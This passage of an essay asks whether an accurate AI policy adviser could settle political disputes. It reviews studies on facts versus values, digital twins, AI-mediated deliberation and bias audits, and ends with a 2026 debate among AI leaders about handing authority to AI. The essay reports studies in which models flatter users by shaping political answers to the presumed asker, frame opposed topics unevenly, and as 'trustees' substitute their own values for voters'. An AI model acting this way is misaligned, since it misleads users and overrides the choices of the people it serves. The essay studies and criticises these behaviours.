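She also ran an experiment in which some people watched a short video about how a tax affects rich and poor, others watched one about its economic effects, and others watched both and heard that a good tax system balances benefits and costs. For the income tax, the video about economic effects convinced people that taxing high incomes does more harm to the economy, but did not change their support for such taxes. The video about rich and poor raised support by about 23 percent of the gap between the parties, and the combined video raised it by about 18 percent.

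This is good evidence that predictions of economic harm do not drive most people's views on income tax. It is weaker evidence that values do, because the video about rich and poor may have changed some people's values, their beliefs, or both. The video opened with facts about how much of the country's income goes to the top, and it also argued that a dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

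### What happens when people learn the facts

A more direct test is to correct a false belief and see whether people's policy views change. Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants their country has. In one study they guessed 28 percent of the population when the true figure was 12 percent. If people oppose immigration because they think there are so many immigrants, learning the correct figure should reduce their opposition.

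In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) tested whether correct information changes people's views, using seven survey experiments over 11 years. They randomly assigned some people to read that, according to the Census Bureau, about 12% of people in the US were born abroad. Some had to guess the figure first, which made the correction more obvious. As John Sides explained in Good Authority, people did learn from the information. In one experiment, the average estimate fell by 6 points among those who only read the figure and by 11 among those who guessed first. But their views on immigration did not change consistently.

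Hopkins and colleagues reported details of several of the experiments in a 2016 draft, using a scale from 1 (increase immigration a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot). In 2006, people who received a correction wanted slightly more restriction than those who had only guessed, 3.74 against 3.51. In 2008, those who read the figure wanted slightly less, 3.53 against 3.83. The researchers found no clear effect when they combined two further experiments from 2010. Correcting people who had greatly overestimated the number of immigrants did not make them more favorable to immigration.

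These experiments show only that one fact, the number of immigrants, had little influence. Someone who worries about wages or crime has no particular reason to change her mind when she hears that there are fewer immigrants than she thought. Sides also mentioned a study in which giving people a broader set of facts, including how well immigrants do economically and whether they learn English, increased support for immigration.

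Other corrections have changed people's views. *Immigration Is Difficult* (2025) reports that informing American voters about immigration policy made them more favorable to immigration. Stantcheva describes an experiment by Kuziemko and colleagues in which support for the estate tax rose sharply after people learned that only about one household in a thousand pays it.

Both of these corrections were about the policy itself. A voter who wants strict but fair immigration rules may favor loosening them once she learns how strict they already are, without any change in her values. Stantcheva's surveys fit this explanation. People's mistakes about current taxes were more closely related to whether they wanted to change those taxes than to whether they considered progressive taxes important for reducing inequality. Some apparent conflicts over values may therefore disappear when people learn what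 the law already does.

### When values affect which facts people accept

All this evidence is hard to interpret because people's values can influence their factual beliefs. Friedman thought that both experts and laymen were tempted to fit their factual conclusions to their values. If they often give in, two people may argue sincerely about job losses when they are really divided by how they feel about employers. New evidence about jobs would then do little to settle the dispute.

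In one experiment, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues showed about 1,100 Americans a small table of invented results that was easy to misread. For some people, the table was about whether a skin cream cured a rash, and those who were good at math tended to read it correctly. For others, it was about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime, and those who were good at math did much better when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, liberals and conservatives with strong math skills disagreed more than those with weak ones.

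Critics, including the psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, replied that such experiments can't easily distinguish wishful thinking from a reasonable use of earlier beliefs. Suppose a study's result is three times as likely if a gun ban works as if it doesn't. Someone who was 80 percent sure that the ban works should become about 92 percent sure, while someone who was 20 percent sure should rise only to about 43 percent. Both have read the study without bias, and they still disagree. Rand, Tappin and Michael Stagnaro later studied a large American sample and found no link between mathematical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

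It matters who is right, because people who merely started with different beliefs should move closer together as good evidence accumulates, if they trust the same sources, but people who accept only the facts that suit them may not.

*Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes* (2026) offers some evidence of motivated reasoning, though the researchers call it only suggestive. They gave Americans correct information about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, and attitudes to immigration changed little. People whose beliefs had been wrong seemed instead to change their standards for what was acceptable. For example, a man who objects that half of immigrants are on welfare might learn that the true figure is much lower, and then decide that this is also too high. The study's 2024 working paper adds that people who reason this way still need a justification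 that seems reasonable to them, which may limit how far they can shift their standards.

The same thing could explain the results on the number of immigrants. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate this number because they dislike immigration, rather than the other way around.

A dispute that seems to be about values can also depend on facts. In Stantcheva's survey, Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to say that people are wealthy because they had more advantages than others. Someone may call the estate tax unfair because he believes wealth comes from hard work, and evidence about luck and inheritance might change his mind.

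Even the economists' stated values depended partly on predictions. Fuchs and colleagues asked them how much they favored redistributing income, then asked again on the assumption that it would do no economic damage. On a 100-point scale, support rose by an average of about 16 points among public economists and 12 among labor economists. An economist who seems to care little about equality may think that redistribution does too much economic damage.

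Asking people whether different facts would change their minds is probably the best way to find out what divides them. If a woman says she opposes street cameras because they don't work, researchers could ask whether she would accept them if they did. Her answer may be wrong, since people can't always predict their own reactions, but it is more informative than the reason she gave first. Fuchs and colleagues recommended that future surveys ask economists which findings would change their minds about a policy.

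### Are most policy questions about values?

Nobody has a complete list of policy questions, so nobody can count how many are about values. The surveys also give a skewed sample, because researchers tend to ask about controversial proposals and not about questions like whether to take lead out of drinking water. A fair count would have to include the many routine government decisions that never become controversial.

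There is some basis for saying that most disagreement over controversial economic proposals is about values. In the survey by Fuchs and colleagues, economists' values had a statistically significant relationship with their views on 10 of the 13 proposals after the researchers allowed for factual estimates. Factual estimates had a significant relationship with those views on only 4 of the 13 after the researchers allowed for values. Two proposals went to both groups of economists, so the 13 include some repetition. These results show that differences in values go along with disagreement, but not that they cause it.

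Disputes over the estate tax, welfare benefits and the minimum wage seem to be more about values than facts. Disputes over school funding are more about facts, at least among economists, as are disputes over rules whose benefits are far larger or smaller than their costs. Disputes over income tax and affirmative action are a mix of both. Immigration is the hardest to classify, since some factual corrections change people's views and others don't.

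None of these studies measured how many questions are preference-sensitive. To find out, researchers would have to decide which values are reasonable, which could be hard, as in the minimum wage example. If 10 of the 1,000 teenagers would lose their jobs, the people who think 10 or 50 raises make up for a lost job would support the increase, and only the person who says 200 would oppose it. Losing a job costs a teenager about as much money as ten of the raises bring in, so that person thinks a lost job is twenty times as bad as the lost pay alone, and researchers would have to make a value judgment to decide whether that is reasonable.

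The share of disputes that are about values may also grow as knowledge improves. Once nearly everyone accepts that lead is poisonous, politicians have little reason to argue about removing it from drinking water, which leaves questions that evidence hasn't settled or can't. Something similar happened with early prostate cancer after the ProtecT trial.

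## What an accurate AI adviser could settle in politics

Suppose a government had an AI adviser that always predicted the consequences of a policy correctly. People who trusted it could stop arguing about how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, or whether street cameras save lives. They could still disagree about how many raises make up for a lost job and how much privacy a life is worth. The argument that the adviser could not settle these questions too has two premises and a conclusion:

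1. On many policy questions, reasonable differences in value weights change which option ranks first, even when everyone agrees about the consequences.
2. Correct predictions of the consequences do not determine what the value weights should be.
3. Therefore, on many policy questions, an AI adviser's accuracy about consequences cannot by itself determine which option should rank first.

The first premise is limited to many policy questions, rather than most, because nobody has counted how many are preference-sensitive. It would be false if nearly all policy questions were like lead in a reservoir, where one option is best under every reasonable set of weights, but the forest and discount rate examples show that they aren't. The premise also depends on there being more than one reasonable set of weights, since otherwise no question would be preference-sensitive.

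The second premise applies a point usually credited to the philosopher David Hume, that facts about how things are do not alone establish how they ought to be. The weight people give an outcome can depend partly on a prediction, as when patients overestimate how miserable an illness would make them. Accurate predictions would therefore change some people's weights, but would seldom determine them completely.

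The conclusion is only about what accuracy can do by itself. An AI might also be able to identify which values are right, or find out what citizens value and add it up. Or its predictions alone might settle so much that the remaining questions would hardly matter.

### How much better predictions would settle

Many political disputes are at least partly about predictions, so an accurate adviser could end a good number of them. The following example is invented. A town on a river must build one of three flood defenses, which all cost the same. Its residents care about how many lives the defense will save over the next fifty years and how many homes the town will have to demolish to build it. The adviser predicts these results:

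| | Lives saved | Homes demolished |
|---|---|---|
| Levee along the river | 20 | 100 |
| Floodway around the town | 30 | 400 |
| Reservoir upstream | 15 | 150 |

Until then, the town had mostly quarreled about the reservoir, because its supporters expected it to save 40 lives. If they had been right, it would have saved more lives and destroyed fewer homes than the floodway, and it would have saved 20 more lives than the levee but destroyed 50 more homes. The supporters may well have suspected their opponents of not caring whether people drowned. But both sides wanted the same things, and the correct forecast ends their dispute. The reservoir saves fewer lives than the levee and destroys more homes, so it is the worse choice however a resident weighs lives against homes.

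The forecast does not choose between the levee and the floodway. Let *v* be the number of homes a resident would give up to save one life. The floodway saves 10 more lives than the levee and destroys 300 more homes, so it is better when

10 × *v* > 300, which means *v* > 30

A resident who would give up 20 homes to save a life should vote for the levee, and one who would give up 50 should vote for the floodway.

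The adviser could settle even this if the numbers were different. If the floodway would save only 21 lives, choosing it over the levee would mean destroying 300 homes to save one more person, and few residents would want that. The adviser might also design a fourth defense that saved 30 lives and destroyed only 100 homes. Everyone could then agree without changing their values, just as a new operation without side effects would spare patients a hard choice. Inventing better options may be more useful to governments than predicting the effects of existing ones.

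However, residents can rule out the reservoir only if lives and homes are all that matter. A farmer who wants water for dry summers has a reason to prefer it, and somebody decided to leave dry summers out of the table. Residents also have to believe the forecast, because they can't wait fifty years to check it.

An accurate adviser would therefore reduce political disagreement, perhaps greatly. The argument concerns the disagreements that would remain, so this doesn't refute it, but the argument is less important than it may first appear.

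### Could an AI know the right values?

Perhaps the residents' disagreement about *v* also has a right answer that a sufficiently intelligent AI could find. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, some people may be better than others at discovering which claims are true. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in his 1972 article "Moral Experts" that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather facts and think, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone who doesn't. An AI could have these advantages to a much greater degree than any philosopher.

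Other philosophers think that what is right depends on what people care about. On their view, there is no correct *v* apart from the residents' own, but the AI could still help them find it. Suppose a resident says she would give up at most 20 homes to save a life, but last year she voted to demolish 60 homes for a safer road that would save one life. If the AI pointed this out, she would have to change her mind about one of them or explain why the two cases differ.

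A realist could also believe that the moral truth is less precise than a number. Someone who would let a stranger drown to save a garden shed is making a mistake, but it doesn't follow that valuing a life at 30 homes is right and valuing it at 35 is wrong. In that case, the AI could rule out extreme weights and the town could still be divided between the levee and the floodway.

Even if there is a correct answer, the residents need some way to tell that the AI has found it. They can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has pointed out that we have no comparable independent check on a supposed moral expert, since we mostly have to compare the expert's judgments with our own. An excellent record of predicting floods wouldn't provide that check, and assuming it did would be what Veatch called the generalization of expertise. The residents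 could still consider the AI's moral arguments, as they might a neighbor's, and accept them on their merits rather than because the AI predicts floods accurately.

Suppose the AI did know the correct *v*, and everyone could see that it did. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund replies to such experts, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that someone who knows what a community should do has the right to make it comply. The residents would have an excellent reason to take the AI's advice, as Groll's patient Bob would with a physician who always knew best, but the decision would still be theirs.

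Respecting that right can do more harm in politics than in medicine. Bob bears the result himself if he wrongly refuses a feeding tube, but if the town wrongly chooses the levee, ten more people drown, some of whom may have voted for the floodway. Someone could reasonably argue that the residents should lose the right to decide when enough lives are at stake. But she would need to defend a view about political authority, and the AI's being right about *v* would be only part of that defense.

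### Could an AI find out what citizens want?

An AI that can work out the residents' own values may not need to know which values are right. In 2018, the researcher César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy," in which each citizen could have a software agent, or digital twin, that learns her preferences and acts for her. Elections make her choose between whole programs, though she may like one party's plans for schools and another's for taxes. Her agent could study every proposal separately, which she doesn't have time to do.

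*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes how Gudiño-Rosero, Hidalgo and another colleague tested the idea. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers had compared pairs of proposals from a set of 67 in the programs of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. The models then predicted the other half's choices from facts such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning.

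The best model predicted voters' choices between proposals correctly about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In most comparisons, the models also did better than a simple rule that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing voters Bolsonaro's. They could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the rule doesn't apply.

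The models were also good at supplementing a small sample. The choices of 5 percent of the volunteers explained only about 30 percent of the variation in the proposals' popularity with the whole group. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised that to about 75 percent.

These models are now several generations old, so newer ones may well do better. But a model given only a woman's age, education and politics predicts what people like her choose, and she may choose differently. The researchers got better results when they gave a model some of a person's own choices, which is closer to what Hidalgo proposed.

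All six models were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education. Unequal errors like these can matter more than the overall error rate. In an invented example, 450 of 1,000 voters support a proposal and 550 oppose it.

| How often the agents are right | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 450 | 550 | Fails |
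| 77 percent of the time for everyone | 473 | 527 | Fails |
| 80 percent for supporters, 70 percent for opponents | 525 | 475 | Passes |

If the agents misjudge supporters and opponents equally often, the vote looks closer than it should, but the majority still wins. If they misjudge opponents somewhat more often than supporters, a minority gets its way.

Someone also has to decide whether a digital twin should vote as the citizen would or in her best interests. Political theorists call a representative who votes as her constituents would a delegate, and one who uses her own judgment about their interests a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles using four language models and 100 fictional American voters. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated each policy's short- and long-term effects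 on the voter, and the researchers calculated a vote from those estimates.

When the trustees gave most weight to the long run, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent, a result most experts would want. But support for more immigration also rose, from 59 to 92 percent, and experts have no consensus on that policy. On contested policies, the trustees tended to move toward the model's answers when the researchers asked for its own view. Agreement with those answers rose from 19 to 62 percent for the fictional Republicans and fell slightly, from 92 to 86 percent, for the Democrats.

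Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off because trustees came closer to the experts on policies where experts agree. But the models' own views already matched the experts' on all of those policies, so the trustees may simply have voted for what the models favored, whether or not experts agreed. The voters were fictional, so nobody could ask them whether the trustees had served them well. On contested questions, a trustee of this kind seems to replace the citizen's values with the model's, which defeats the purpose of a digital twin.

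### Finding common ground

People can also change their minds when they hear from one another, which a prediction of their current views would miss. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a system that uses people's opinions and criticisms to write a statement they can all support. The experiments included 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

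In a typical session, five people each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system then used the predicted rankings to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. The participants ranked these themselves and criticized the winner, and the system wrote new versions in response.

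When participants compared the system's statements with a human mediator's, they preferred the system's 56 percent of the time. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when people only read each other's opinions. The human mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so a skilled professional might have done better. The groups had no power to change the voting age, and people may be less willing to compromise when they have that power.

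A statement that everyone supports may not answer a preference-sensitive question. Everyone in the river town could agree to "protect lives while keeping as many families as possible in their homes" and still be divided between the levee and the floodway. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this problem on a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. The study compared ten ways of writing a group statement, using other language models as judges. The statements that best represented the agents' views tended to be vague, and the ones specific enough to act on had less support.

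The website also shows what can happen when people leave deliberation to their agents. Opinions that agents wrote from their memory of users were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users could correct anything an agent had said for them, but only 8 of the 91 who submitted opinions through the site's own agents revised one. Some of the rest were probably satisfied with what their agents wrote, but others may never have read it.

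Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to produce agreement may conflict with genuine deliberation, and that Habermas did not want discussion steered toward consensus. In the river town, a lasting disagreement about *v* might be the most important thing for the council to know, and a well-written compromise could hide it.

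Even an AI that knew exactly what every resident wanted would need a rule for combining their preferences. The choice of rule can matter even without voting cycles. Suppose ten residents rate the two remaining flood defenses from 0 to 10, and three of them would lose their homes to the floodway.

| | Rating from each of the seven others | Rating from each of the three | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
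| Levee | 6 | 5 | 57 | 5 |
| Floodway | 9 | 1 | 66 | 1 |

The floodway wins if the AI adds up the ratings, and the levee wins if it maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied resident. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss both kinds of rule in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* and note that designers can adjust the system to fit different ideas of fairness. More information about the residents' preferences would not show which idea is right. Adding ratings also assumes that one person's 9 means the same as another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate.

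The same article stresses that the Habermas Machine's statements are proposals for people to accept or reject, not binding policies. Digital twins need the same limit, because a correct prediction of a citizen's vote is not her decision, just as a prediction that Bob will refuse his feeding tube is not his. The exception is a citizen who has chosen to let her agent vote for her.

### Values in the adviser's answers

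This section has so far assumed that the adviser reports consequences without taking sides. If its reports favor some values over others, citizens can't simply take the facts from the AI and weigh them by their own values. Accuracy still can't settle preference-sensitive questions, but it becomes harder to divide the work between the AI and citizens.

An AI adviser's values can influence its advice, as a physician's can. To call a levee "safe," the adviser has to judge how much risk of being wrong is acceptable, which is known as inductive risk. The wording of its forecasts can also favor one side.

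Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, looked for this kind of uneven treatment. They gave models matching requests about politically opposed topics, such as gun control and gun rights, and had another model judge whether the answers used the same tone and framing. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of criticisms of Christianity, but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms.

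| | Even framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47% | 88% |
| Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model | 21% | 52% |
| Qwen3-14B after training for consistency | 62% | 95% |

The researchers also measured helpfulness because a model could frame everything evenly by refusing to say anything definite. The last row suggests that developers can remove much of the unevenness. But an accurate adviser shouldn't treat two opposing policies evenly if the evidence against one is much stronger. It should criticize that one more. The scores also depend on the judge, which was GPT-5.5 itself.

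In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether a model's answers to political questions depend on who is asking. They gave six models questions from American opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 questions that most divided the parties, they also varied one sentence in which the asker described their own politics.

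| Who was asking | Share of questions on which a model's answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| No description | 70 to 77 percent |
| A progressive Democrat | 85 to 93 percent |
| A conservative Republican | 14 to 43 percent |

All six models leaned left by default, as did the four that Fulay and colleagues tested. But all six gave mostly Republican-leaning answers to a conservative Republican. When the researchers asked which answer a person who gave no self-description wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' answer about 75 percent of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the apparent lean comes from models adapting their answers to a presumed asker, often an academic researcher.

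An adviser is sometimes right to adapt to the user. If a resident says she would give up 50 homes to save a life, the adviser should recommend the floodway to her and the levee to a neighbor who would give up only 20, but it should tell both of them that the floodway would save 30 lives. The survey questions mostly asked for opinions, so the study doesn't show that models also change their factual predictions to please people. If they did, opposing sides in a dispute could consult the same adviser and get different predictions.

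Citizens can partly protect themselves by asking the adviser for predicted outcomes separately from any recommendation, and by having someone with opposing politics ask the same question. If the predictions differ, at least one of them is wrong. If only the recommendations differ, the disagreement is probably about values.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much power people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills connected this view with earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to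 turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In a 2024 essay, Amodei had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, possibly on principles derived from human values. But he had also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei rejected the report the same day in a long post on X. Castro (2026) covered his reply for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. The table combines the positions reported in the two articles.

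| | Stated position |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | It is "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will to AI. AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even at some cost in efficiency or security. |
| Anthropic's spokesperson | Amodei has often argued for human control, and the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | People should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. |
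| Sam Altman, OpenAI | A gradual handover is a "terrible idea," and people should keep control of the future. |
| Dean Ball, OpenAI | The expectation of a handover is very common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it. |
| Axios | It stands by its reporting. |

Amodei pointed to essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight, but *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the topic. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what their companies build.

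According to Mills, people who favor handing some decisions to AI argue that refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone. They make the same argument about self-driving cars, which they say people should use if the cars prove safer. This reasoning is good where everyone wants the same result. If an AI closes the river town's floodgates faster and more reliably than the night watchman, the town should probably let it. But its record with the floodgates doesn't justify letting it choose between the levee and the floodway.

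Amodei drew a similar line between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is useful, but tasks can involve trade-offs too. Self-driving cars that go more slowly will kill fewer people but take longer to arrive. A drug designer may have to accept worse side effects to extend patients' lives. If no person decides how to weigh these outcomes, the system will use whatever weighting it happened to learn in training.

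Wang and Altman's position leaves a similar gap, because people can have the final say without making the value judgments. A town council that voted on every recommendation would still formally be in control. But if it always approved the adviser's top-ranked option and never asked how many homes the adviser had counted as equal to one life, the adviser's *v* would determine where the water went.
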